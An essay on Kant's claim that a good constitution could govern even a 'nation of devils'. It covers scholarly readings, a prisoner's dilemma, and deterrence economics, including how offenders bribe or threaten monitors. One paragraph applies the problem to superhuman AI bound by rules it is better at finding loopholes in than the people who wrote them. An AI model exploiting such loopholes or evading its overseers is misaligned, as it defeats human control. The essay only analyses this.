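# Kant's claim that a well-designed state could govern even a nation of intelligent devils

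## What did Kant say about a nation of devils?

The "nation of devils" is a thought experiment by the German philosopher Immanuel Kant (1724–1804). In *Toward Perpetual Peace*, a short 1795 work on how states could end war, Kant wrote that the problem of setting up a state has a solution "even for a nation of devils (if only they possess understanding)". These devils are rational beings who act only from self-interest. Each needs the law to protect them but would like to be exempt from it. Kant claimed that a good enough constitution could get them to behave in public like law-abiding citizens, without making any of them a better person.

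Kant uses the line in his essay to answer an objection to republics. Quoted alone, it sounds like a broader claim that sound institutions can do without virtue.

Kant gave the essay the form of a peace treaty. Six preliminary articles forbid practices that keep wars going, among them secret reservations in peace treaties, such as the one France and Prussia had signed at Basel that year. Three definitive articles set out the lasting conditions of peace: every state should be a republic, free states should form a federation, and states should not treat peaceful foreign visitors as enemies. The French Revolution was an important influence on the essay. Pauline Kleingeld (2006), in *Kant's Theory of Peace*, traces how the republican ideal became more central to Kant's political thought after France became a republic. The devils appear after the articles, in a First Supplement on the "guarantee"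 of perpetual peace, where Kant asks what in the ordinary course of the world might push people to do what they ought to do but mostly don't.

### A state of angels

Kant writes that the republican constitution is the only one that fully fits the rights of human beings, but that it is also the hardest to establish and even harder to preserve. Many people therefore say that it would take a state of angels, because creatures with selfish inclinations could never maintain anything so sublime. Kant replies that such a constitution could work even for a nation of intelligent devils, so human selfishness does not prove that it cannot work for us.

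Kant does not name the "many". In a footnote to her 1903 translation, Mary Campbell Smith points to Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who had written in *The Social Contract* (1762): "Were there a people of gods, their government would be democratic." Rousseau used "democratic" in a strict sense, for a government in which the citizens who make the laws also carry them out. Such a government needs a state small enough for all the citizens to know one another, simple manners, near equality of rank and fortune, and little or no luxury. Rousseau thought that none of these could exist without virtue.

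Kant was harsher than Rousseau on that kind of democracy, which he called a form of despotism. Their real disagreement is about whether a state needs virtue. A few lines earlier in his chapter, Rousseau notes that Montesquieu made virtue the principle of republics, and corrects him by saying that every well-constituted state needs it to some degree. Kant claims that a well-designed state could govern even intelligent devils who have no virtue.

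The members of what Kant calls a republic are free as human beings, dependent as subjects on one common body of law, and equal as citizens, so the term means more than a state without a king. Equality here means that nobody may put another person under a legal obligation without coming under a law by which the other could bind him in the same way. This rule excludes private exemptions, so beings who each want one are a severe test of it.

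Kant's republic also separates making laws from carrying them out, and it governs through representatives. He thought a monarch could rule in this spirit, and he noted that Frederick II of Prussia at least said he was the highest servant of the state. He thought an assembly in which everyone decides everything could not rule this way. Most of what people now call democracies would be closer to Kant's republic than to what he called "democracy".

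Kant was already suspicious, in this part of the essay, of judging a constitution by the people who run it. Titus and Marcus Aurelius ruled Rome as well as anyone has. Yet Titus left the empire to Domitian and Marcus Aurelius left it to Commodus, although both heirs had shown early that they were unfit to rule. Kant says a good constitution would have kept them out. He takes the same thought much further with the devils, since a nation of them would have no good rulers at all.

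### Intelligence or understanding

Kant's German phrase is *selbst für ein Volk von Teufeln (wenn sie nur Verstand haben)*, and English translators word it differently. *Of the Guarantee for Perpetual Peace*, a widely read version of the supplement, has "a race of devils, if only they are intelligent". Campbell Smith has "granted that they have intelligence", and Jonathan Bennett's plain-English version has "as long as they can think".

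*Volk* is easier to translate. It is the ordinary German word for a people, and Kant uses it at the start of the same paragraph for any people that has to form itself into a state. His argument is about a political community, so "nation" is a better translation than "race," which makes the devils sound like a species.

*Verstand* matters more. In Kant's technical writing the word names the faculty of concepts, which he distinguishes from reason. In everyday German, to have *Verstand* is to have one's wits about one. Gehad Marcon Bark (2025), in *Would devils be devils with theoretical reason alone under a Kantian account?*, suggests that Kant may have meant the looser, everyday sense, something like skill in fitting means to ends. On that reading the devils need to be able to work out which conduct serves their purposes. Bark adds that Kant says understanding is all the devils need for the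 problem to have a solution, and does not say that it is all they have. (Scholars dispute what else a devil's mind contains.)

The English translation affects what readers think Kant promised. Because intelligence comes in degrees, "if only they are intelligent" suggests that cleverer devils would be easier to govern. "If only they possess understanding" reads as a minimum that a being either meets or doesn't. The German fits the second reading better, because *wenn sie nur* introduces a simple condition. Kant doesn't say what happens when devils far exceed that minimum.

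### The problem as Kant states it

Kant puts the problem in quotation marks, as if setting an exercise. It begins with a multitude of rational beings who together require general laws for their preservation. Unlike the devils of folklore, they don't want to destroy everything, and each of them is safer and better off with law than without it.

Kant also says that each devil is secretly inclined to make an exception of himself. A devil wants a law against theft because it protects his own goods, but he wants it to bind only the others. He keeps this secret because announcing it would put them on their guard.

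The task is then to organise these beings under a constitution so that their conflicting private intentions check one another. Kant does not ask the designer to remove or even weaken these intentions. He judges success only by the devils' public conduct, which must be the same as if they had no such intentions.

"It must be possible to solve such a problem", he goes on, and the reason he gives is brief. The task does not require anyone to know how to improve people morally. It requires knowledge of what he calls the mechanism of nature, here the regular way in which selfish inclinations produce actions and collide. With that knowledge one could direct the conflict so that people compel each other to submit to coercive laws. (In a second paper on the subject, *Evil, yet righteous* (2025), Bark treats this coercion as pivotal to the whole thesis.)

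Kant's argument is weaker than its confident tone suggests. He shows that the problem is manageable in kind, because it requires arranging forces rather than moral reform. It does not follow that there is an arrangement that would work, and he does not describe one here.

Kant's one piece of evidence is that existing states, though badly organised, already come close in their outward conduct to what the idea of right prescribes. He says inner morality is certainly not the cause. Two of the English versions, *Of the Guarantee for Perpetual Peace* and Bennett's, have Kant speaking of foreign relations, which would be an implausible claim about the Europe of 1795. The German is *im äußeren Verhalten*, "in external conduct", and the contrast is with what goes on inside people. So the evidence is that most subjects of imperfect states mostly obey the law. This supports Kant only if he is right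 about why they obey, which he asserts without argument.

Kant also makes a small shift from the objection, which was about a republic, to the problem of "establishing a state". A tyranny that terrified its devils into good behaviour might pass the test of public conduct, but it wouldn't answer the objection that a republic needs angels. Kant's reply works only if the devils' state is a republic.

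### Good citizens and good people

Kant says that such a constitution forces a person to be a good citizen even if they are not morally good. In his ethics, a morally good person does what is right out of duty, while a good citizen only has to obey the law, whatever the motive. A merchant who pays his taxes in full only because he expects an audit is a good citizen, but his payment has no moral worth.

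For Kant, right (the domain of law and the state) had always been about conduct, so he was not lowering its standards to suit devils. As Kleingeld explains, he defined right as the restriction of each person's freedom so that it is compatible with everyone else's under a general law. If I stay off my neighbour's land, his freedom is secure whatever my reasons. A state of perfectly obedient devils would therefore fully satisfy the requirements of right without meeting any of the requirements of morality.

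Kant then writes that we should expect the good moral education of a people to follow from a good constitution, rather than the reverse, which many of his readers would have assumed. If a good constitution required good morals, the objection that only angels could form a republic would stand, since no people could have a republic until it was already virtuous.

Kant does not say in this passage how law might improve morals, but Kleingeld draws an explanation from his other writings. On this account, peace allows money that would otherwise go to armaments to be spent on education, and people gradually come to see as right what they first accepted out of self-interest. In his drafts for the *Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant wrote that once laws secure freedom externally, the maxims of inner self-government can "come alive", and that these maxims in turn make the laws easier to uphold.

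On Kleingeld's account, Kant admitted that a peace resting on self-interest is fragile, and he expected moral growth to make it more stable over time. The devils are in a harder position than human beings because by hypothesis they never improve, so their peace would remain fragile.

### What nature guarantees

So far the claim is only that such a state is possible. The guarantee is supposed to add that nature pushes people toward it. When Kant says that nature "wills" something, he means that it comes about whether or not people choose it, not that nature imposes a duty on anyone. He compares speaking of Providence as if one knew its plans to putting on the wings of Icarus, so he prefers the more modest word "nature".

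In each of Kant's examples, motives that are not noble move people towards an arrangement that reason would also recommend. Driftwood makes treeless Arctic shores habitable, and war drives people to live there. Within a state, selfish inclinations obstruct each other. Even a people with no internal quarrels would have to organise itself under public laws to defend itself against its neighbours. Between states, the spirit of trade works against war, since governments depend on money.

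Kant writes that nature wills "irresistibly" that right should finally prevail, but he ends the supplement much more cautiously. He says the guarantee is not certain enough to foretell the future of peace. It is adequate only "from a practical perspective", meaning that it makes the goal more than a fantasy and so leaves us with a duty to work for it. In his preface to Campbell Smith's translation, R. Latta ties this to Kant's general division between theoretical reason, which concerns knowledge of what happens, and practical reason, which concerns what we should do. We cannot know that perpetual peace will come, but if pursuing it is a duty, we are entitled to believe that it can.

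"Guarantee" is a strong word for what Kant offers. He gives no evidence here that devils, or people, will in fact arrive at a good constitution, and he does not claim to.

### The devils' problem as a game

Twentieth-century game theorists studied a situation much like the one Kant describes and called it the prisoner's dilemma. In a version with two devils and one rule, such as a rule against stealing, each devil either keeps the rule or breaks it. An illustrative number represents how well each devil does.

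| | Second devil keeps the rule | Second devil breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **First devil keeps the rule** | 48 for each | 12 for the first, 50 for the second |
| **First devil breaks the rule** | 50 for the first, 12 for the second | 25 for each |

If the second devil keeps the rule, the first gets 48 by keeping it too and 50 by breaking it. If the second breaks it, the first gets 12 by keeping it and 25 by breaking it. The first does better by breaking the rule in both cases, and the same is true for the second. So both break it and get 25 each, when they could each have had 48 by keeping it.

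Kant's clauses match the table fairly well. The devils need general laws for their preservation, which corresponds to the gap between 48 and 25. Each secretly wants an exemption, which corresponds to the gap between 50 and 48. A decent person might ignore this second, small gap, but Bark observes that for a devil, even the slightest chance of going unpunished would make breaking the law the better choice.

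Kant's essay also gives a basis for the 12. In a footnote, he argues that a neighbour who lives under no law wrongs me even if he never attacks me, because his lawlessness takes away my security. A devil who keeps the rule among rule-breakers lacks security for the same reason, and he would be foolish to stay in that position.

Solving Kant's problem means getting both devils to the top left corner of the table while each still privately wants his 50. Nothing in the table could do this, because it has no judge or police. It also leaves open who would set them up and who would restrain them afterwards. And it has only two players, while a nation has millions, most of whom never meet.

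The table also doesn't depend on how clever the devils are, as long as they can read it. Kant required a devil to understand enough to see what serves his ends, but didn't ask what much greater understanding would do. A more intelligent devil might see better how much he benefits from general laws, or how to break them without getting caught, and we can't tell from Kant's argument which effect would be stronger. Superhuman AI makes the question practical, because its makers have no sure way to give it good values and may have to rely on rules instead. By superhuman AI, I mean AI systems more capable than people at most tasks that bear on power, including planning, persuasion and invention. The rules would have to constrain agents who are better at finding loopholes than the people who wrote them.

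## What is a devil, and what does its understanding do?

Kant says very little about the devils beyond the problem they pose, and commentators have interpreted them in rather different ways. The devils would be much easier to govern on some interpretations than on others, and on one they might not be evil at all.

### Prudent devils

The German philosopher Otfried Höffe gave the simplest reading in a 1992 essay, *Even a Nation of Devils Needs the State*. As Bark reports, Höffe's devil acts only from prudence when dealing with others. He cooperates when it benefits both sides, and otherwise he lies and cheats without hesitation.

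"Prudence" is a technical term here. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant distinguished rules of skill, which tell people how to reach whatever end they happen to have, from rules of prudence, which tell them how to secure their own happiness. A doctor who wants to cure a patient and a poisoner who wants to kill one both need to know what the drug does, and Kant saw no difference between them as far as skill goes. Nagl-Docekal's paper *Klugheit* (2025), titled with the German word for prudence, takes Kant's condition "if only they have understanding" to mean prudence in this sense, the ability to calculate one's own interest rationally.

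With that ability, a devil can see that he is safer where everyone obeys the law, predict what a court will do if he is caught, and tell when nobody is watching.

Bark agrees that the devils are selfish calculators but thinks Höffe emphasises the wrong trait. In *Evil, yet righteous*, Bark argues that a devil's defining trait is his willingness to exempt himself, even from laws that protect the whole group. Kant plainly thinks organising devils is a problem, and it would not be one if self-interest led them smoothly into cooperation. Bark's devils are also more violent than Höffe's. They would subdue, enslave and kill each other for gain, and without coercion they would prefer barbarism to law.

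Kant's German gives Höffe some support on this last point. The English translations describe the devils as "requiring" general laws, which could mean that they need the laws without noticing, as a plant requires water. But Kant's verb is *verlangen*, which ordinarily means to ask for or demand something when the subject is a person. So the devils seem to want the laws. Bark's devils, who don't care about their mutual preservation, fit this clause badly.

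They fit the next clause well, where each devil wants to be the exception. Höffe and Bark stress different gaps between payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma. Höffe stresses the 23 points a devil gains when everybody keeps the law, which give him a reason to welcome a constitution. Bark stresses the 2 more he gains from an exemption, which give him a reason to break it once it is in place. Barbarism would attract a devil only if he expected to win a lawless fight. Kant doesn't describe such a devil, but he doesn't quite exclude one either, since he speaks of what the devils need as a group.

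Kant held, as Bark points out, that even well-disposed and law-abiding people need a state, so wickedness is not the only reason the devils need one. Two honest neighbours can disagree about where a boundary runs, and neither has the authority to settle it for the other. Geismann (1996), in *World Peace*, traces the lack of peace outside a state to the same source, because nothing brings people's spheres of action into harmony in advance, whatever their motives. Even a state of angels would therefore need a judge, and a nation of devils would also need someone to enforce the judge's verdicts.

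### Understanding and nothing else

In *A Constitution for a Race of Devils* (1995), William Clohesy reads the word *Verstand* (understanding) strictly. His devils have only theoretical reason, the capacity to grasp how things are and how they work. They lack practical reason, which, on Kant's account, people use to set their own ends and recognise duties. Clohesy also notes that Kant says the problem can be solved *for* devils, which might not mean that devils can solve it.

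Such beings could not write a just constitution, because they would have no idea of justice. In Clohesy's account, a "wise and extraordinarily patient lawgiver" supplies the constitution from outside. The devils obey it because they see that it serves their interests better than any other system would.

Clohesy had a good reason for wanting an outside lawgiver. If devils could arrive at a just constitution by calculation alone, justice would seem to be a product of calculation, but Kant held that it comes from practical reason.

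Kant's wording does not settle whether the devils solve the problem themselves or someone else solves it for them. The word "for" is ambiguous, as is the German *für*, and a puzzle that is soluble even for a child is usually one that the child can solve. Kant addresses the problem to an unnamed organiser, who is to arrange the devils and their constitution, and this supports Clohesy's reading. But a few lines later Kant says that the members of a people "compel each other" to submit to coercive laws, which sounds more like something they do themselves. *Kants Volk von Teufeln und sein Staat* ("Kant's nation of devils and its state") treats the devils as prudent profit-maximisers who can solve the problem on their own.

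Bark attacks the other half of Clohesy's reading, the claim that the devils have only understanding. Kant says only that they need understanding. A musician needs technical skill to perform a piece, but it doesn't follow that she is incapable of any other kind of thought.

Bark's main argument is about what kind of beings the devils would be if Clohesy were right. Kant distinguished animal choice, in which sensory impulses directly cause behaviour, from human choice, in which impulses influence a person but lead to action only when the person takes them as a reason to act. In his lectures on ethics, he illustrated this with torture, saying that a person can refuse what the torturer demands even under the cruellest treatment. Because people choose in this way, their actions are their own, and others can hold them accountable.

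A being with theoretical reason alone would have no such power. Nature would fix its ends, such as food and safety, and it would use its intelligence only to find the means. Bark compares it to a robot or a machine. It could do terrible damage, but it would be no more evil than a wolf. Bark also notes a paradox. Kant once described instinct as the voice of God, which all animals must obey, so a devil of this kind would be obeying God when he preserved himself at everyone else's expense.

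Kant's text mostly supports Bark. Kant attributes evil intentions to the devils, which makes little sense if they can't be evil. He also calls them *vernünftige Wesen*, rational beings, and the adjective comes from *Vernunft* (reason), not *Verstand*. Bark adds that the phrase about making an exception of oneself echoes the *Groundwork*, where a person who breaks the moral law still recognises that it is valid and merely allows himself an exception. This evidence is weaker than the rest, because a devil could want a law against theft to bind everyone else without thinking he has a duty to keep it. Clohesy isn't fully consistent, since he also writes that the devils are capable of moral thought and have renounced it, which beings without practical reason could not do.

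Bark's own devil is therefore a full agent. He could act from duty, and he always puts his own interest first.

Whether the devils are calculating animals or wicked people hardly matters for whether penalties would work, since both would respond to the same fine if they made the same calculations. But it matters a good deal for what kind of state they could have. The citizens of Kant's republic put each other under legal obligations, and Geismann explains that right, in Kant's sense, covers only relations that are possible through people's freedom. Clohesy's devils, taken strictly, therefore could not owe each other anything. An outsider might stop them from hurting one another, but this would be closer to keeping animals than to governing the republic Kant had to defend.

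### Why the law binds and why devils obey it

Most Kant scholars read the passage more modestly, separating what makes a law binding from what gets people to obey it. Suppose a borrower repays a loan only because she is afraid of the bailiffs. Her fear explains why she pays, but not why she owes the money, since she would owe it even if there were no bailiffs.

On the standard view, the example of the devils concerns only obedience to the law. Bark quotes several versions. Allen Wood takes Kant to mean that reason requires a just society in which external coercion would be enough to protect rights, even among beings with no moral virtue. Bernd Ludwig reads him as saying that any "motivating mechanism", including self-interest, can lead people to obey the law. Katrin Flikschuh says that the variety of motives matters only for enforcement and does not support self-interest as the basis of justice.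 Wolfgang Kersting likewise denies that "prudence in the service of self-interest" could make law binding.

If self-interest made the law binding, a devil who found a perfectly safe way to steal would lose his obligation along with his reason to obey. The law would then stop binding the people it is most important to bind. On Kant's view, the thief still has the obligation and lacks only a motive to obey, which the state can supply by threatening him.

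Bark accepts all this as an account of what makes law binding, and it is convincing. But it leaves out Kant's prediction about conduct. He writes that the problem can be solved, which means that devils really would behave under some arrangement. The fact that a law permits any motive for obeying it doesn't show that self-interest is a strong enough motive.

*Kants Volk von Teufeln und sein Staat* raises this doubt. It argues that Kant's own accounts of preventive coercion and punishment presuppose that most members of the community accept the law voluntarily, and that a liberal legal order cannot survive for long without the loyalty of most of its citizens. If so, Kant's claim fails however clever the devils are, because they have no loyalty. But whether a legal order could last without loyalty is partly a question of fact, which an argument about what Kant's theory presupposes can't settle.

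### Can a devil be righteous?

Bark thinks the standard view also overlooks what kind of principle Kant's universal principle of right is. In his lectures on ethics, Kant distinguished principles for judging whether an act is right from principles that move someone to perform it. The universal principle of right, which concerns only conduct, is a principle for judging.

So a devil who keeps a just law out of fear fully meets its standard, with no allowance made for his bad character. Bark calls him "righteous".

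Geismann explains why Kant left motives and ends out of the standard. Law exists to settle conflicts, and people come into conflict through what they do. If Robinson Crusoe eats a banana, Friday can no longer use it, whether or not he wanted it. The law has to settle who may use which bananas, and it can do so without considering what either man wanted. By the same logic, as Bark observes, nothing Crusoe did before he met Friday was legally right or wrong.

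Bark's claim is about actions, although "righteous" in English sounds like praise for someone's character. The claim also assumes that coercion is in place and that the laws are just. A devil who robs his neighbours on a tyrant's orders is obedient but not righteous. Within those limits, the claim seems correct.

A state therefore can't tell from its citizens' lawful conduct which of them are devils. Johann Benjamin Erhard made a similar observation in *Devil's Apology*, an essay from the same year as Kant's *Toward Perpetual Peace*. He wrote that full compliance with the law doesn't prove a moral disposition, because a person may comply for fear of setting others an example of disobedience. This motive is rather sophisticated, since a devil who has it worries about what his crime would teach his neighbours as well as about the police.

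### Evil for its own sake

The devils discussed so far all want something for themselves. Popular imagination also includes devils who do harm for its own sake. In *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793), Kant denied that human beings could be diabolical in this sense, with evil itself as their motive. He thought an evil person still recognises the moral law but ranks self-love above it.

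By that definition, the devils of 1795 are not diabolical. They have the ordinary human fault, only they have it all the time.

Kravitz (2025), in *Kant's Diabolical Evil Reconsidered*, draws attention to a related contrast in Kant's *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797). Some people break the law by occasionally exempting themselves from it. A diabolical being would make breaking the law its rule, which Kant says is impossible for a human being. The devils wish to be an exception, which puts them on the human side of this contrast. Bark's description of devils who always follow self-interest does not give them a rule of lawbreaking, because such devils will keep the law whenever it serves their interest. Someone whose rule was to break the law would do so even against his own interest.

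Kant's denial has struck some readers as naive. The philosopher John Silber objected that experience plainly shows people defying the moral law, and that Kant's ethics is inadequate for understanding Auschwitz. Kravitz replies that Kant was describing the structure of a human will, which no historical event could change. Kravitz traces the limit to something humans can't know about the origin of the moral law.

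Even if Kravitz is right about Kant, his reading gives little help to anyone designing a constitution. A man who ruins himself to ruin an enemy acts from hatred. Since hatred is an inclination, Kant's scheme would place him among those who put self-love above the law, so he isn't diabolical in Kant's sense. Such a man can exist, and he will be much harder to govern than a thief.

We can see why by adding to the prisoner's dilemma a court that always catches an offender and fines him 5. A selfish devil whose neighbour keeps the law will now keep it too, because breaking it would leave him with 45 instead of 48.

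Suppose instead that he is spiteful, and that every point his neighbour loses is worth half a point to him. Breaking the law still brings him 2 points directly. It also takes his neighbour from 48 points to 12, a loss of 36, which he values at 18. His total gain is 20, so he will break the law and pay the fine of 5. To deter him, the fine would have to be more than 20, and higher still if he hated his neighbour more. But a court can't take more than he has, so no penalty will deter a devil who would give up everything to see his neighbour ruined.

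Strong spite also destroys the devils' common interest in having laws. Each devil is 23 points worse off without law, but one who enjoys his neighbour's loss more than he minds his own will still prefer to have none. Kant's claim therefore covers selfish devils and perhaps mildly spiteful ones, but not very malicious ones.

### What the claim assumes about the governed

A penalty can deter a selfish devil only if he can foresee it, and Kant had little confidence in foresight. In the appendix to *Toward Perpetual Peace*, he writes that reason can't survey the whole chain of causes well enough to predict with certainty whether our actions will turn out well or badly, though he thought it shows us clearly enough what duty requires. A person with a conscience can therefore rely on duty when the consequences are unclear, but a devil has only his predictions to guide him, so his good behaviour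 depends on their accuracy.

On any of the readings that make the devils selfish, Kant's claim depends on six assumptions about them:

1. **They can suffer harm.** Bark infers this from the devils' need for laws that preserve them. A being that nothing could injure or destroy would have no use for such laws.
2. **They are vulnerable to one another.** It is not enough that they are mortal, since the law can't protect anyone from old age. The danger has to come from other devils, and it has to run in every direction. If one devil could hurt the rest and they could not hurt him back, he would have little reason to accept the same rules as they do.
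3. **Each does better under common law than without it.** This must hold for every devil taken singly. A law that raised the total while leaving some of them worse off would give those devils a reason to bring it down.
4. **Each wants an exemption for himself.** This assumption is what makes the problem hard. If the devils had no such wish, someone could simply announce the law and they would keep it.
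5. **They foresee consequences.** They don't have to predict everything, but they must connect an offence with its likely penalty, and a penalty that comes later must still count for something when they decide.
6. **Penalties move them.** The state must be able to take away something that a devil values more than whatever he gains from the crime. This fails for the very spiteful, and it would fail for any being with nothing that a court could reach.

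## How could a constitution make devils obey the law?

Kant gives the designer of a constitution two tools. One is coercion, where the state threatens lawbreakers with a penalty and carries out the threat. The other is to arrange selfish inclinations so that, in the wording of *Of the Guarantee for Perpetual Peace*, "one moderates or destroys the ruinous effect of the other". He presents both within a few sentences and never explains how they connect. The most natural connection is that penalties deter the devils and rivalry among them exposes offences, since a state can punish only those it hears about.

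In the *Doctrine of Right*, which W. Hastie translated as *Kant's Philosophy of Law*, Kant explains why coercion has a place among free citizens. He argues that a wrong hinders somebody's freedom, so force that stops the wrong hinders a hindrance and is right. A creditor's right to his money, for example, means that he may use force to make the debtor pay, and that this is consistent with everyone's freedom, including the debtor's. It doesn't mean that he can make the debtor feel an obligation. Kant compares a system of such rights to bodies moving freely under the law of action and reaction, where every push meets an equal push back. The comparison is imperfect because courts miss many offenders, and a devil will consider his chance of escaping punishment when deciding whether to obey the law.

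### When a penalty is enough

The usual model of a devil's decision whether to break the law comes from Gary Becker's essay *Crime and Punishment* (1974), first published in 1968. Becker assumes that a person commits an offence if he expects to gain more from it than from any other use of his time and resources. On this account, criminals have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different costs and benefits. This assumption closely fits the definition of a devil, though it is debatable as a description of people.

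Suppose that breaking a law brings a devil a gain G. There is a probability p that someone catches him, and the penalty then costs him F. As in Becker's formula, he keeps the gain either way. So he ends up with G if he escapes and with G − F if he doesn't, which averages out at G − pF. If others also refuse to deal with him once they know what he did, he loses the future benefits of those dealings as well, which we can call L. He will obey when

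**G < p × (F + L)**

Take a breach that brings in 100 and carries a penalty of 500, and leave future dealings aside for now. The devil obeys if p is above one in five. At 19 per cent he would make an average profit of 5 by breaking the law, and at 21 per cent an average loss of 5. (If the court also takes back what he gained, the threshold falls to about 17 per cent.)

A devil who is indifferent to risk considers only the probability of being caught multiplied by the penalty. A 2 per cent chance of losing 5,000 deters him as much as a 20 per cent chance of losing 500. Catching people is expensive, so a state that wants to save money will be tempted to catch few offenders and punish them harshly. Becker thinks this may explain why English-speaking countries did so in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

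Devils may not be indifferent to risk. Becker shows that offenders who dislike risk respond more to a harsher penalty, while offenders who enjoy it respond more to a higher chance of conviction. Judges often say that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity, which on Becker's model would mean that offenders enjoy risk. Kant doesn't say whether devils do, so a constitution meant for any kind of devil should not rely on rare, severe punishments.

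### Rivals as detectives

Because a devil wants the law to bind everyone else, he is on its side in every case but his own.

A devil may want thieves punished without being willing to go to any trouble over it. Reporting a thief takes time and makes an enemy, while the whole neighbourhood shares the benefit. Each devil would rather free-ride, benefiting from others' efforts without contributing. Rivals have a stronger motive to report each other because they gain something their neighbours don't share. A wine merchant who exposes a competitor for watering his wine may pick up the competitor's customers.

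Suppose that a rival has a 5 per cent chance of detecting the breach in our example, and that he reports whatever he finds. One such rival would not deter the offender, who expects to lose 25 and gain 100. But if there are ten rivals, each with an independent 5 per cent chance, the probability that they all miss the breach is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 per cent. That leaves a 40 per cent chance of detection and an expected penalty of about 200. Even five rivals would be enough, with a chance of about 23 per cent, and none of them needs any good will towards the victim or the state.

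The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that rivals detect breaches independently. Suppose nine breaches in ten leave no trace, and each rival spots half of those that do. Each rival still detects 5 per cent of all breaches, as before. But ten rivals together now detect barely 10 per cent, because they all miss the breaches that leave no trace, and adding a thousand more would hardly help. A designer therefore needs people who look in different places, such as customers, suppliers and employees as well as competitors.

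### The price of silence

The rivals are devils too, so an offender can try to buy them off. In *Corruption and optimal law enforcement*, Polinsky and Shavell (2001) model the bargain between an offender and the official who has caught him. If nothing discourages corruption, any bribe smaller than the fine leaves both of them better off, and in the model they always agree on one.

In one numerical example, officials catch 11 per cent of offenders, and the fine is $10,000. With honest officials, the law deters anyone who would gain less than $1,100 from the offence. Corrupt officials accept $7,000 bribes instead of imposing the fine, and also extort money from innocent people by threatening to frame them. The law then deters only those who would gain less than $539.

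The same thing can happen with our ten rivals. Each has a 5 per cent chance of detecting a breach, so together they average half a detection per breach. If a rival will keep quiet for 100, the offender pays about 50 on average for a breach that brings in 100, and crime is profitable again. It stops being profitable only when the price of silence rises a little above 200.

The state can raise the price of a rival's silence by rewarding reports. A rival who could earn 300 by reporting will not keep quiet for 200. The offender will never pay more than the 500 he stands to lose, so a reward above 500 prevents bribery. A smaller reward can still prevent the crime, even if it leaves bribery possible. With a reward of 210, an offender could afford to bribe a rival who caught him, but a devil who thought ahead would see that the bribes would cancel out his gain, and he would obey.

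Devils are also hard to bribe. Polinsky and Shavell note that an official who has taken the money can still threaten to report the offender and demand more, and an offender who expects this won't pay. The official can solve this problem by giving the offender the evidence or by building a reputation for keeping such bargains.

Secrecy can make the bargain even harder to strike. In *Making Corruption Harder*, Ortner and Chassang (2017) study a state that varies the rewards at random and tells only the monitor the size of his own. Suppose that rewards of 100, 300 and 500 are equally likely, and that the offender can make a single offer. A third of rivals would accept just over 100, and two thirds would accept just over 300. With either offer, an offender caught by a rival loses about 367 on average, compared with 300 if everyone knew that the reward was 300. Ortner and Chassang find that such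 randomness doesn't always help, because its value depends on what the two sides already know about each other.

Large rewards create a serious problem, however, because a devil who can earn 500 by reporting a crime will also report crimes that never happened. Polinsky and Shavell point out that framing innocent people is not only unjust but also weakens deterrence, because people are deterred by the difference between the punishment they can expect if they offend and the punishment they can expect if they don't. Suppose the court punishes 40 per cent of the guilty but also 25 per cent of the innocent. Breaking the law then adds only 15 percentage points to a devil's risk of punishment. This is an expected loss of 75, so he will break the law to gain 100.

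The state can punish false accusers, and in Polinsky and Shavell's model it should punish them as heavily as it can. Opposed interests also help here, since an accused devil has the strongest reason to expose false evidence against him. But a judge has to decide between the accuser and the accused, and judges can take bribes too.

An offender may also find threats cheaper than bribes, since a threat costs him nothing as long as it works. Chassang and Padró i Miquel examine schemes that rely on informed witnesses when the offender can credibly threaten to retaliate against anyone who seems likely to have talked. A reward of 500 won't persuade a rival who expects to lose 600 through retaliation, so the state would have to protect him, hide his identity or pay him more.

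### Does enforcement have to be nearly perfect?

Bark makes a more basic objection to Clohesy's outside lawgiver. If the slightest chance of escaping punishment tempts a devil, one violation would probably lead to others until a state became impossible. The law would therefore have to work like a law of nature, with a legislator and judge as omniscient and omnipotent as God. Even the most trivial offences would have to be punished harshly, and Bark thinks such a lawgiver would look more like a sadistic despot than a patient sage.

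The objection should apply to Bark's own devils as well as Höffe's. Yet in *Evil, yet righteous*, Bark relies on coercion in a well-organised republic to make devils behave rightly. Both claims can be true only if such a republic can enforce its laws almost perfectly, or if enforcement doesn't need to be that good.

The condition for obedience suggests that a devil would obey the law even if he had more than a slight prospect of getting away with breaking it. With ten honest rivals, our devil has a 60 per cent chance of getting away with it, but he still loses 100 on average if he tries, so a devil with understanding would obey.

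Bark's lawgiver also has more power than he needs. Detection and severity can substitute for each other, so a state that detects nearly every crime can use mild penalties, while one that detects few can compensate with harsh ones. Harshness has limits, because if theft and murder carry the same penalty, a thief faces no greater penalty for killing the witness.

Bark's chain reaction is a danger only when penalties are too weak. In the prisoner's dilemma, a fine of 5 was enough to keep a devil obedient while his neighbour obeyed. But he gains 13 by breaking the rule if his neighbour breaks it too, so once lawbreaking spreads, the same fine is too small to make him obey again. An expected penalty above 13 makes obedience the better choice whatever the neighbour does, so one crime gives nobody else a reason to commit another. But the state has to keep up its rate of detection when many devils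 offend at once and its courts will be busiest.

Exclusion from future dealings makes the state's task easier. Suppose that a devil known to be a cheat loses trade worth 300 to him, on top of the penalty of 500. The chance of detection needed to deter him then falls from 20 per cent to 12.5 per cent, and three independent rivals are enough to provide it instead of five. Traders who can find another partner will avoid a known cheat for their own sakes, so the state has to make his record public but needn't order anyone to shun him.

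But exclusion also makes a rival's silence worth more to this offender. He now loses 800 if the rival reports him, so he would pay up to 800 to prevent it. The reward for reporting must therefore exceed 800 to rule out every bribe. The fine of 500 no longer covers that, so the state would have to add more than 300.

Part of Bark's objection still holds. The chance of detection varies, and a devil can choose when to break the law. If he finds a purse on an empty road, it doesn't matter to him that rivals detect 40 per cent of thefts in the market. Many people would return the purse, or at least hesitate, but every devil would keep it. Devils would therefore commit a crime whenever they could do so safely.

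Whether this defeats Kant depends on how strictly we read him. Stealing purses fails his test of public conduct, but the existing states he offers as evidence also fall short of it, though they come close. A state can survive many such thefts, and Becker treats it as an ordinary question how many offences a society should permit, because preventing all of them would cost too much.

### Offences that penalties cannot deter

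Some offences are beyond the reach of this kind of deterrence even when detection is good.

Polinsky and Shavell cap the fine in their model at the offender's wealth, since a court can't take more than that. A gain of 100 will therefore tempt a devil who has only 80 to lose, even if he is certain to be caught, unless the court can recover what he took. Prison and death allow heavier penalties, but Kant saw that even the threat of death can fail to deter. In *Kant's Philosophy of Law*, he considers a shipwrecked man who pushes another off a plank to save himself. No law could deter him, Kant says, because an uncertain death sentence can't outweigh the fear of certain drowning. Kant still thinks the man does wrong but holds that a court cannot punish him.

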